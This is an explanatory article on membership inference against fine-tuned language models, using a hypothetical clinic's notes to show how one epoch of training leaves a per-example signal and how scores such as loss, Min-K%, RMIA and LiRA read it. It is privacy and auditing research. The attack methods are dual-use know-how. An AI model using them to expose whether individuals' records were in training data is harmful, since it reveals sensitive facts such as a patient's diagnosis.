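# Why a single epoch of fine-tuning can expose individual training examples

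## Fine-tuning, epochs and membership inference

Membership inference is the task of working out from how a trained model behaves whether a particular example was in its training data. For a language model, the example is a piece of text, such as an email, a news article or a patient's medical note. Privacy researchers treat success at the task as evidence that the model leaks information about its training data.

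Developers usually build language models in two stages. In pretraining, they train a network on an enormous general collection of text, typically going through it about once. In fine-tuning, they or someone else train the result further on a smaller and usually narrower dataset. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five common membership tests on pretraining text and found that they did little better than guessing. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *SOFT*, found much the same on a pretrained model, but such tests did far better after a single pass of fine-tuning. So an outsider can detect much more after one pass of fine-tuning than after one pass of pretraining.

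### One pass over a clinic's notes

Given the text so far, a language model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of one. Suppose a clinic wants a model that drafts notes in its house style. It downloads a general-purpose model, the *base model*, and fine-tunes it on 4,000 of its own notes. One note contains the words "start oral methotrexate". If each word is one token, the base model might give them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1.

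The *loss* on a text is the average negative logarithm of such probabilities:

$$L(\theta; x) = -\frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_n}{n}$$

Here $x$ is the text, $n$ is its number of tokens, and $\theta$ is the model's weights, which are its adjustable numbers. The probability that the model gives to the token in position $t$, given the tokens before it, is $p_t$, or in full $p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1};\theta)$. The loss for the three words is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.30) / 3, or about 1.46. A lower loss means the model predicted the text better, and a model that assigned probability 1 to every correct token would have a loss of zero.

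Training changes the weights so as to lower the loss on the training texts. The clinic's software takes a *batch* of notes, say eight, and computes the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, write this *gradient update* for image classifiers, and the same rule serves for text:

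$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \sum_{x \in B} \nabla_\theta L(\theta_t; x)$$

$B$ is the batch and $\eta$ is the *learning rate*, a small constant that sets the length of the step. Each note in the batch adds its own term to the sum. If the three words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 after training, the loss on them has dropped from 1.46 to 1.17.

An *epoch* is one pass over the whole dataset. With 4,000 notes in batches of eight, an epoch takes 500 updates, and each note is used in exactly one of them unless the clinic filed a duplicate. Each use of a note in an update is called a *presentation*. Three epochs would take 1,500 updates, with three presentations per note.

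The drop in loss from 1.46 to 1.17 doesn't by itself show that the clinic trained on this note. The loss would probably also fall on a note the clinic had left out, because the model has learned the clinic's abbreviations and usual drug names. The *membership signal* is only the part of the drop that comes from training on that particular note.

### The membership game

To isolate that part, researchers use a game in the style of cryptography. A challenger gathers a training set that excludes one chosen note, $x$, and flips a fair coin. On heads the challenger adds $x$ to the set, making it a *member*; on tails the challenger leaves it out, making it a *non-member*. The challenger trains the model, then gives the model and $x$ to an observer, who guesses whether $x$ is a member. An observer who learns nothing from the model is right half the time. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022)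 defines the observer's advantage as twice the probability of a correct guess, minus one, so random guessing scores 0 and perfect play scores 1.

Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021), in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, describe this fixed-record game and several variants, and point out that a success rate means something different in each. Every round of the fixed-record game requires a training run, so experimenters often train one model and test the observer on many texts, some from the training set and some not. This takes much less compute, but the members and non-members are now different texts, and the observer may be able to tell them apart without learning anything from the model.

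*Member–non-member shift* is a difference between members and non-members that is unrelated to training, as when the clinic's training notes date from 2023 and the comparison notes from 2024. *Pretraining–fine-tuning shift* is the difference between the base model's original training data and the fine-tuning data, as when the first is web pages and the second is clinical shorthand.

A text can also enter the training data at two stages, pretraining and fine-tuning. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) therefore have the challenger flip a separate coin for each stage to decide whether to include the text. The clinic's patients have reason to care whether their data was used in fine-tuning, though an observer may not know whether the same text was also used in pretraining.

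### Scoring the guesses

The observer gives each text a score and calls it a member if the score exceeds a threshold. The simplest score is the negative loss, which should be higher for training texts because the model predicts them better. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both the *true positive rate*, the share of members the observer correctly identifies, and the *false positive rate*, the share of non-members the observer mistakes for members.

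The usual summary over all thresholds is the *AUC*, or area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It equals the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

Take five of the clinic's training notes and five notes it held back, and score all ten with two different tests:

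| | Scores of the five members | Scores of the five non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Test A | 0.90, 0.80, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25, 0.15, 0.05 |
| Test B | 0.50, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.02 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 |

There are 25 ways to pair a member with a non-member. Under test A, the five members win 5, 5, 3, 2 and 1 of their comparisons, for a total of 16. Under test B, four members win 4 comparisons each and the fifth wins none, which also totals 16. Both tests therefore have an AUC of 16/25, or 0.64, which many readers would find unremarkable.

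Suppose the observer will accept no false positives. With test A, a threshold of 0.5 identifies two members and no non-members, which is a true positive rate of 40% at a false positive rate of zero. With test B, a non-member's note has the highest score, so any threshold high enough to exclude it identifies no members. Test A therefore exposes two patients even though its average performance is mediocre.

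Carlini and colleagues made this argument with a starker example. An attack that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and guesses about everyone else has an AUC barely above one half. They also showed the opposite failure on a real image classifier. A loss test was right about membership for 60% of images overall, but among the 1% with the lowest loss, which the test ranks as the most likely members, it was right only 48% of the time. They recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%.

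Ten notes are too few to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is one error among 1,000 non-members. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, used 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on Wikipedia text for three epochs and reached an AUC of 0.98. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, they correctly identified 14.0% of the members, or roughly 1,400, and wrongly flagged ten non-members. They therefore missed 86% of the members under this strict test, even though the AUC looks like near-total exposure.

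Such an accusation is less trustworthy when members are rarer, so even a low false positive rate can be too high for naming individuals. If only 100 of 100,000 candidates are members, the same two rates give about 14 correct accusations and 100 false ones.

### What the observer can see

An observer with only a chat window sees generated text. Some interfaces also return token probabilities, from which the observer can compute a loss. An observer who has downloaded the fine-tuned model has its weights and can run any computation on them. At any of these levels of access, the observer may also have the base model, which is often free to download.

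Researchers classify these cases as black-box, grey-box or white-box access, but they use the terms inconsistently. Salem and colleagues count knowledge of the public base model as grey-box access, while Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, use the term for an observer who holds some of the training data. Describing what the observer has access to is therefore safer than relying on these labels.

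Token probabilities alone may be a poor guide to membership. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) studied a case close to the imaginary clinic, using Llemr, a question-answering model that its developers had fine-tuned on de-identified hospital records. The average loss was 1.96 on members and 2.22 on non-members. Yet the loss test had an AUC of only 0.54, and at a false positive rate of 1% it caught 1.46% of members, where guessing would catch 1%. Presumably the records vary so much in how predictable they are that a difference of 0.26 in average loss is little help in classifying any one of them.

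A *reference model*, which has not trained on the example, helps with this by giving the observer an estimate of how well the text would be predicted anyway. Good reference models can take a lot of compute to train. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, pretrained more than 4,000 of them, but their attacks still had an AUC below 0.7 under typical one-epoch pretraining.

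An observer can often use the base model as a reference model for a fine-tuned one, because the two differ only in the fine-tuning. In *JUMP*, Jun and No (2026) measured how much this helps on two diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens in parallel instead of writing from left to right. Their method's mean AUCs were 0.90 and 0.94 with the base model, compared with 0.61 and 0.64 for a version that didn't use it.

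The base model is an imperfect reference because it has not been trained on the clinic's house style. Marek and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned in the same way on other data from the same source worked better, with the base model second. They compared models trained under differential privacy, a formal limit on how much any one example can influence the result, so the ranking may not carry over exactly to ordinary fine-tuning. Few outsiders will have other notes from the clinic to train the better reference, but anyone can download a public base model.

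### Why membership matters

In the membership game, the observer already has the note and learns whether the model was trained on it. Salem and colleagues give the example of a model trained on the records of patients with an infectious disease. Anyone who establishes that a person's record was in the training set learns that the person was infected.

Wu and Cao trace membership inference to a 2008 genetics paper by Homer, Szelinger and colleagues. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* showed that it was possible to tell whether a known person's DNA was in a pooled sample, even when that person had contributed less than 0.1% of it. A published response, *Needles in the Haystack*, explains the principle. Each person in the pool shifts the frequencies of genetic variants slightly towards their own, and although the shift in any one variant is too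 small to notice, the shifts across many variants together can be noticeable. Later researchers applied the idea to neural networks.

Auditors can also use membership inference. A developer would like to show that the test fails on private data, while a copyright holder might want it to succeed, as evidence that a company trained on a particular book. Duan and colleagues also mention benchmark contamination, where a model has trained on the questions meant to evaluate it.

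European law adds a further reason. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation doesn't apply to anonymous information, so a company can benefit from calling its model anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance to national privacy regulators, held in an opinion that AI models trained on personal data cannot always count as anonymous and that regulators must decide case by case (EDPB, 2024). Its later slides list resistance to membership inference among the things to test when assessing a claim of anonymity (EDPB, 2025). The outcome could therefore depend on the choice of test. An auditor whose test left out the base model might well have passed both of the models that Jun and No attacked.

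## What one training step does to the example it uses

Every membership test, whether or not it uses the base model, relies on a change that training made to the weights. In a single epoch, each note contributes directly to that change through one gradient update. We can estimate the size of that contribution with a short calculation.

### The change in loss from one update

Most training software averages the gradients in a batch instead of summing them. Let $B$ now stand for the number of examples in the batch and $g_k$ for the gradient of the loss on example $k$. The update is then

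$$\theta' = \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{k=1}^{B} g_k$$

Take any text $x$, in the batch or not, and let $g_x$ be the gradient of its loss at the old weights. If the step is small, the change in the loss on $x$ is roughly its slope times the change in the weights. This is the first-order approximation:

$$L(\theta';x) - L(\theta;x) \approx -\frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{k=1}^{B}\langle g_x, g_k\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. It is positive when training on the two examples would change the weights in similar ways and near zero when the changes would be unrelated. When it is negative, training on one example raises the loss on the other.

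If $x$ is in the batch, the sum includes the inner product of $g_x$ with itself. This is $\lVert g_x\rVert^2$, the squared length (or *norm*) of the gradient, and it can't be negative. Call it the *own term*. Had the clinic left $x$ out and put another note $x'$ in its place, that note would have contributed $\langle g_x, g_{x'}\rangle$ instead. The membership signal from the update is the difference:

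$$\frac{\eta}{B}\left(\lVert g_x\rVert^2 - \langle g_x, g_{x'}\rangle\right)$$

Replacing the note instead of dropping it keeps the two training runs the same length. Otherwise, the effect attributed to $x$ would include general learning that any extra note would have produced.

Suppose the batch holds one note, the learning rate is 0.001, the own term is 100, and the inner product with another of the clinic's notes is typically 30. An update on $x$ lowers the loss on $x$ by 0.001 × 100 = 0.10, and the loss on a similar note that the clinic held back by 0.001 × 30 = 0.03. An update on a substitute would also have lowered the loss on $x$ by 0.03. The membership signal is the difference between the two reductions, 0.07.

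Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, used the same approximation to estimate how one training example affects a prediction. They track the loss on a test example each time training uses the training example. The ideal form of their method assumes plain gradient descent with one example per batch, which the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic.

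### What other notes would have taught anyway

The 0.03 in the illustration comes from what the clinic's notes have in common. Suppose they all abbreviate methotrexate as "MTX", which a model trained on web pages predicts badly. Training on any of the notes then changes the weights in much the same way. Chatterjee (2020) proposed in *Coherent Gradients* that gradient descent generalises because gradients from similar examples reinforce each other, so the update is strongest in directions that help many examples at once. A patient's unusual combination of drugs appears in only one note, so its gradient gets no such reinforcement.

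The split is easy to write down. Let $\bar g$ be the average gradient over the clinic's notes and $r_x = g_x - \bar g$ the part particular to $x$. Averaged over all possible substitutes, the membership signal becomes

$$\frac{\eta}{B}\langle g_x, r_x\rangle$$

In the illustration, if the two parts are at right angles, the shared part contributes 30 of the own term's 100 and the particular part contributes 70.

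*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) extends this to a whole dataset with a measure called coherence, which is the average inner product between examples' gradients divided by the gradients' average squared norm. At a coherence of 1, all the gradients are identical, so an update on $x$ affects $x$ just as an update on any other note would, and there is no membership signal. If the invented numbers were typical of the clinic's notes, the coherence would be 0.3.

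*Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* (2025) describes training methods that Zielinski and colleagues built in 2020 to suppress directions that few examples support. These methods greatly reduced the gap between training and test performance, even when many of the labels were wrong. This intervention is better evidence than a correlation would be, but it concerns average performance, not the exposure of any one example.

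The signal is negative for some members. If a note's own term is 20 and its typical inner product with other notes is 30, training on another note in its place would typically have lowered its loss more than training on the note itself did. This can happen to a short, formulaic note that the rest of the dataset covers well, and an observer looking for an unusually low loss would probably miss such a note.

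The own term also contributes only once per epoch, while the shared part contributes at every update. The inner products must shrink as the model learns what the notes have in common. If each of the clinic's other 3,999 notes lowered the loss on $x$ by 0.03, the total fall would be about 120, but the loss started at a few units at most and can't go below zero. Even so, shared learning can account for most of the fall over an epoch, although no other single note lowered the loss on $x$ as much as $x$ itself did.

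The part of a training step's effect that is particular to its example isn't tied to the exact wording either. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, trained a small language model on Wikipedia text and had another model paraphrase some of the passages. They then ranked about 1,000 training passages by their estimated effect on the loss for each paraphrase. The original passage ranked 7th on average for its paraphrases, and about 69th for new text that only had a similar topic. A paraphrase of a training note may therefore look partly like a member of the training set, even though the clinic never trained on it.

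### Badly predicted tokens

The own term is larger for some tokens than for others because of the model's last layer. This layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is the vector of predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the correct token's entry.

A simplified version of the "start oral methotrexate" example has a vocabulary of only three words. The base model gives "methotrexate" a probability of 0.1, "prednisone" 0.7 and "antibiotics" 0.2. The gradient is (−0.9, 0.7, 0.2), so a step in the opposite direction raises the score of "methotrexate" and lowers the other two. Its squared length is 0.81 + 0.49 + 0.04 = 1.34. If the model had given "methotrexate" 0.95 and one other word 0.05, the squared length would be only 0.005, less than 1/250 as much.

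Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) call this quantity *token energy* in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*. It is zero for a perfect prediction and approaches 2 when the model is nearly certain of a wrong token. An undecided model produces less. If it gives the correct token a probability of 0.1 and spreads the rest thinly over thousands of others, the energy is about 0.81. For the weights of the last layer, a token's own term is its energy times the squared length of the internal vector the layer uses to compute the scores. The same error signal passes backwards through the network to the earlier layers.

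*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) separates this error signal from the model's internal measure of how similar two examples are. The similarity stays relatively stable during training, while the error signal changes and sets the strength and direction of learning. The model therefore learns little from seeing a token again if it already predicts that token well.

Ilić and colleagues tested the prediction about hard tokens by comparing each fine-tuned model with its base model and counting how often the correct token had moved up in its ranking of possible next tokens. In GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, when the fine-tuned model's top guess was wrong, the correct token had moved up 69% of the time in members and 52% in non-members. When the top guess was right, the figures were 32% and 28%. They found the same pattern, with smaller gaps, in a 7-billion-parameter model trained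 on news and a 3-billion-parameter model trained on code.

The 52% for non-members shows how much fine-tuning improves predictions on text it never used. Part of the contrast comes from the measure itself, since a token that the base model already ranked first can't move up. Still, the direction of the contrast agrees with the calculation, and some membership scores use individual tokens for this reason.

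A hard token can expose a training example if its gradient is unusual as well as large, but a large gradient alone may not. The base model predicts "MTX" poorly in every note, so that token's gradient is large but mostly shared across notes. The digits of a patient's record number are also hard to predict, and they appear in no other note. Two theoretical studies reach similar conclusions about unusual examples. *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* (2023) finds that when an attacker tries to tell whether a given gradient was included in a batch's average, atypical gradients are easier to identify. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé, 2026) shows that in linear models, exposure depends on an example's loss and its *leverage*, a measure of how unusual its features are. In experiments beyond linear models, the paper's score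 identified the most exposed examples better than loss or gradient norm alone.

### Learning rate and dataset size

The formula also makes the signal proportional to the learning rate, and an informal experiment shows the effect. In *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, Howard and Whitaker (2023) describe fine-tuning a model on multiple-choice science questions and seeing the training loss fall abruptly at the start of each new epoch, from 0.8 to 0.5 after the first epoch and from 0.5 to under 0.2 after the second. They first suspected a bug, and then that the model was recognising questions it had seen once.

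To check, they trained for two epochs with the batches in the same order each time, while the learning rate rose over the first tenth of each epoch and then declined. Early in the second epoch, the loss didn't immediately drop on batches first used at a low learning rate. It then fell sharply on batches from the high-rate period and rose again on those from the end of the first epoch, when the rate had come back down. Since the order was fixed, the same number of updates separated the two uses of every batch, so recency is unlikely to explain the pattern. General improvement doesn't explain the sharp fall either, because the loss on held-out questions rose at the same time.

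*In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) later measured membership directly. The experimenters divided a training set into ten parts and trained the model on them in a fixed order. At a constant learning rate, the later parts were more exposed. When the schedule lowered the rate towards the end of training, exposure dropped sharply in the last parts, even though the model had seen them most recently.

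The proportionality holds for one update but can disappear over a long run. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) reports fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model at three learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.0004 until the training loss was almost zero. The attack's AUC was 0.84 at the lowest rate and peaked at 0.88 at the middle one. Once the loss on every member is close to zero, a higher rate can do little to lower it further.

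Dataset size doesn't appear in the formula. Each note gets one term of its own per epoch, whether the clinic has 4,000 notes or 400,000. Size matters indirectly because, in a larger dataset, more updates come after a typical note's own update and can overwrite its trace. Ilić and colleagues found that their attack weakened only gradually as they increased the training set from 10,000 texts to 250,000.

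### Overfitting and individual exposure

Developers usually watch for overfitting by measuring the loss on held-out validation data. They stop training if this loss starts to rise while the training loss keeps falling. A model that passes this check may still have a membership signal.

In an early formal treatment, *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) define overfitting through the *generalisation error*, the average loss on new examples minus the average loss on training examples. They use a known result that this error equals a measure of stability, which is the average increase in loss on a training example after replacing that example with a fresh one and retraining. This is the same comparison as the substitute note above, but over a whole training run. The average membership signal, measured in loss, is therefore the generalisation error.

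Overfitting is enough to cause some exposure. Yeom and colleagues describe an attacker who calls an example a non-member with a probability proportional to its loss. If the loss has a maximum, this attacker's advantage equals the generalisation error divided by that maximum. For a classifier that is right on 95% of its training examples and 85% of new ones, the advantage is 0.10.

A language model's loss has no upper limit, so the theorem applies only if the loss is capped, and the guaranteed advantage can be tiny. In Nemecek and colleagues' study of hospital records, the average loss on members and non-members differed by 0.26. With a cap of 10, that gap would give this attacker an advantage of 0.026.

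A model can leak its training examples without overfitting, though. To prove this, Yeom and colleagues constructed a training algorithm that uses secret keys to plant extra responses in the model, which an accomplice can later query to check whether an example was in the training set. The model generalises almost as well as one trained normally, yet it reveals almost all of its training set. They also built a version that worked with image classifiers. But the construction needs a trainer who wants to leak the data, so we can learn little from it about ordinary fine-tuning.

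For an honest clinic, the more relevant problem is that generalisation error is an average. Suppose training leaves no membership signal on 3,990 of the 4,000 notes but lowers the loss on the other ten by an extra 2.0 each. The average gap is 0.005, which the clinic could easily dismiss as noise even though ten patients may be badly exposed.

Validation loss is a still weaker warning, because it can improve while the gap opens. In the illustration, the update lowers the loss on the held-out note by 0.03, so a developer watching the validation curve would see only an improvement. Ilić and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss for each model to avoid artefacts of overfitting, and still got the AUC of 0.98 on GPT-2. Carlini and colleagues had already found in 2021 that image classifiers with higher test accuracy were more vulnerable.

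Validation loss can also be misleading when it rises. In the third epoch of one of Howard and Whitaker's runs, it rose while accuracy on the held-out questions kept improving. They attribute this to overconfidence, since the loss heavily penalises confident mistakes.

### Where the approximation fails

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, compared the change in loss predicted by the first-order approximation with the actual change for single gradient steps on GPT-2. The typical error was under 5% at a learning rate of 0.001 and under 10% at 0.0001. They think the error is larger at the lower rate because the change in loss is so small that numerical errors are large relative to it. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on school mathematics problems, one per batch, and found that the first-order prediction nearly matched the measured change through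 14,000 updates.

Both groups measured how an update affected other texts. An update usually has a larger effect on the training text itself, so the approximation may be less accurate for the own term than it was in their measurements.

The main thing it leaves out is curvature, the rate at which the slope of the loss changes along the step. With curvature $\lambda$ and one note per batch, the fall in loss is closer to

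$$\eta\lVert g_x\rVert^2\left(1 - \frac{\eta\lambda}{2}\right)$$

At the illustration's learning rate of 0.001, a curvature of 200 would reduce the fall in loss from 0.10 to 0.09. A curvature of 2,000 would cancel the fall, and a higher curvature would make the step overshoot and raise the loss on the note it was meant to fit. Large steps are risky for the same reason, since doubling the learning rate doubles the share of the fall that curvature cancels.

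The approximation still holds for large batches, but the own term is smaller. With eight notes per batch and the same learning rate, the loss on $x$ falls by about 0.039 if $x$ is in the batch and 0.030 if a substitute takes its place, so the signal is less than 0.009. Developers often raise the learning rate when they use larger batches, which restores some of the signal.

Many developers also clip gradients, shrinking the batch's average gradient whenever its norm exceeds a limit. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 with a limit of 1. In the one-note illustration, the gradient has a norm of 10, so this limit would cut the step to a tenth of its size under plain gradient descent. If the substitute's gradient also had a norm of 10, the signal would fall from 0.07 to 0.007. Some privacy methods go further by clipping each example's gradient separately and adding noise.

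The biggest practical complication is that most developers use the Adam optimiser instead of plain gradient descent. Adam scales each weight's step according to the size of that weight's recent gradients. It also keeps a running average of past gradients, so a note's gradient affects many updates. At the usual setting, about a tenth of that gradient enters the update for the note's own batch, and the rest is spread over later updates.

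Ren and colleagues show that Adam's scaling changes how much each weight counts in the inner product. The own term stays positive, because it is a sum of squares with positive multipliers, but its size can change greatly. Within a single Adam run, Ding and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between the plain inner product and an example's actual effect on validation loss. A formula that included Adam's scaling reached 0.999. They also estimated each example's value under Adam and under plain gradient descent by retraining the model on many random subsets of the data. The two sets of values were almost uncorrelated, at 0.06. An auditor who ranked the clinic's notes by plain gradient norm could therefore flag the wrong patients if the clinic had trained with Adam.

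## How membership is read from a model's outputs

An observer can only test the finished model, not see the clinic's training updates. The loss test often works badly because loss depends far more on how predictable a text is than on whether the model trained on it.

In the clinic's example, training lowered the loss on "start oral methotrexate" from 1.46 to 1.17. Suppose a note that the clinic held back from training contains "follow up in two weeks". Doctors write this so often that its loss is already 0.65 under the base model, and it is 0.60 under the fine-tuned model. An observer who takes the phrase with the lower loss to be the training example would wrongly pick the one from the held-back note. Correcting for how predictable a phrase was before fine-tuning is the *calibration problem*, and most membership scores are attempts to solve it.

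### How variation between texts hides the signal

Suppose that the scores of members and non-members both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same standard deviation, or *spread*, and that the two averages differ by some *gap*. Then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{gap}}{\text{spread}\cdot\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because the AUC compares two texts, and both of them vary.

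In the earlier illustration, one update left a membership signal of 0.07. If the losses on the clinic's notes have a spread of 0.5, the AUC is about 0.54. If subtracting the base model's loss from the fine-tuned model's loss cuts the spread to 0.1, the signal is still 0.07, but the AUC rises to about 0.69. Under the same assumptions, the subtraction raises the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate from 1.4% to 5.2%.

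The formula fits the hospital records that Nemecek and colleagues studied. The gap in average loss was 0.26 and the AUC was 0.54, which implies a spread of about 1.8. With that spread, the formula predicts that the loss test would catch about 1.5% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, and the measured rate was 1.46%.

### Scores that need only the fine-tuned model

The raw loss score, $-L(\theta;x)$, makes no correction for difficulty.

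A cheap correction is to divide by how well the text compresses:

$$S_{\text{zlib}}(x) = -\frac{L(\theta;x)}{C(x)}$$

Here $C(x)$ is the text's size per character after compression with the standard program zlib. A text scores highly if its loss is low for its complexity. But zlib exploits only repetition within the text. It compresses "methotrexate" about as poorly as twelve random letters, although the word may appear thousands of times in a language model's training data. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the correction on the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned on the Khan Academy part of Cosmopedia, a collection of text generated by another language model. The correction raised the AUC only from 0.568 to 0.583.

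*Min-K%* looks at the hardest tokens and ignores the rest. If $M$ is the set of the k% of tokens to which the model gives the lowest probabilities, the score is

$$S_{\text{Min-K}}(x) = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{t\in M}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1};\theta)$$

The idea is that an unseen text is more likely to contain a few very surprising tokens. But a patient's record number is surprising whether or not the model was trained on the note, and a held-back note made of common words may contain no surprising tokens.

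*Min-K%++* tries to fix this by standardising each token's log-probability, replacing it with

$$\frac{\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1};\theta)-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability under the model's own predictions at that position. In the three-word vocabulary used earlier, the model gave "methotrexate" 0.1, "prednisone" 0.7 and "antibiotics" 0.2. This puts "methotrexate" about 2.1 standard deviations below the mean. Had the model been undecided among dozens of drugs, a probability of 0.1 would have been nothing unusual.

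Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026), in *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, compute Min-K%++ differently, taking the mean and standard deviation over all the tokens in the text, so two results with that label may not be comparable. The evidence that either refinement helps is mixed. Ilić and colleagues found that Min-K%++ did worse than raw loss in all nine of their main comparisons. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* reports that Min-K% raised the AUC from 0.770 to 0.837 on medical questions and answers, but made almost no difference on news summaries.

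Another approach is to create slightly altered copies of the text and check whether the model assigns a lower loss to the original than to the copies. This takes around 100 runs of the model per text, compared with one for raw loss. In *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, this approach did worse than raw loss on every combination of model and dataset in the main comparison.

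### Comparing with a reference model

A reference model gives a direct estimate of how difficult a text is. Write $\theta_0$ for its weights. The two simplest scores are the difference and the ratio of the losses:

$$D(x) = L(\theta_0;x)-L(\theta;x) \qquad\qquad R(x) = -\frac{L(\theta;x)}{L(\theta_0;x)}$$

With the base model as reference, the difference in loss is 0.29 for "start oral methotrexate" and 0.05 for "follow up in two weeks", so the order is now right. The ratio also orders them correctly, since the loss fell to 80% of its old value on the first phrase and only to 92% on the second. The ratio gives more weight to a fall of a given size if the base model's loss on the text was already low.

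The subtraction helps only if the two models find the same texts difficult. If their losses each have a spread of $\sigma$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the difference has a spread of

$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

Cutting the spread from 0.5 to 0.1, as in the illustration, requires a correlation of 0.98 between the two models' losses. At a correlation of 0.5, the difference varies as much as the raw loss, and below that, subtracting the reference model's loss increases the spread.

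The *likelihood-ratio attack*, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, goes further by asking what the loss on this particular text would be with and without training on it. The observer trains many reference models, some on datasets that include $x$ and some on datasets that don't. This gives two distributions of the loss on $x$, and the score is the ratio of their densities at the loss that the target model actually has:

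$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p\big(L(\theta;x)\mid x \text{ in training set}\big)}{p\big(L(\theta;x)\mid x \text{ not in training set}\big)}$$

Suppose models trained on a certain note have an average loss of 1.20 on it, other models average 1.27, and both groups have a spread of 0.05 from one training run to the next. If the clinic's model has a loss of 1.18 on the note, that loss is about 4.7 times as likely if the note was a member as if it was not. Differences between notes no longer matter, because LiRA compares the model's loss on a note only with other models' losses on the same note. If every note had these figures, the gap between the average losses would still be 0.07, but the AUC would be about 0.84.

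LiRA is hard to use because it can take hundreds of training runs and requires data that resembles the target's training set. Few outsiders have the compute or the data to use it on a private clinic's model.

*RMIA*, the robust membership inference attack, needs only a few reference models. It compares $x$ with a collection of other texts $z$, usually ones that the target didn't train on:

$$S_{\text{RMIA}}(x) = \Pr_{z}\left[\frac{p(x\mid\theta)}{p(x)}\Big/\frac{p(z\mid\theta)}{p(z)}\ \geq\ \gamma\right]$$

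Here $p(x)$ is the average probability that the reference models give to the text, and $\gamma$ is a constant that the observer chooses, often close to 1. With $\gamma = 1$, the methotrexate note scores 0.93 if fine-tuning raised its relative probability more than that of 930 out of 1,000 comparison notes.

With a single reference model, this simple version ranks texts in the same order as the difference in loss, if both use the same measure of probability. The comparison texts then mainly help with choosing a threshold, since they show how large a change is normal for a non-member. If they come from a different source than the clinic's notes, the threshold could be badly wrong.

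### Why the base model is a good reference

The base model shares the fine-tuned model's architecture, vocabulary and pretraining, so the two tend to assign low probability to the same texts. For example, both assign low probability to a word that was rare in the pretraining data.

Ilić and colleagues measured how much this match matters using GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on news articles. Their score had an AUC of 0.895 with the base model as reference, 0.789 with a smaller relative of GPT-2, and 0.591 with a randomly initialized copy of GPT-2-XL. The last result suggests why pretraining is harder to audit, since a model has only random weights before pretraining.

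A better language model can be a worse reference. When Chen and colleagues replaced their reference, the base Pythia-2.8B, with the larger Pythia-6.9B, the AUC of their own score fell from about 0.84 to 0.77, roughly the same as with the smaller Pythia-1.4B. A reference is useful if it makes the same mistakes the target made before fine-tuning, and a stronger model makes different ones.

A mismatched reference model can also make the attack much weaker at low false positive rates while barely changing the AUC. Jawad and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3-0.6B on clinical notes and tried the older Qwen-2.5-0.5B as the reference. The AUC fell from 0.884 to 0.872, while the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% fell from 38% to 28%.

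The base model hasn't learned the house style, though, and learning it lowers the loss on some texts much more than on others. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* provides the clearest evidence against relying on the base model. After two epochs of full fine-tuning, comparison with the base model had a higher AUC than raw loss in only five of nine tests, and never by more than 0.03. On a set of medical instructions, the comparison identified 7.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, while raw loss identified 26.6%.

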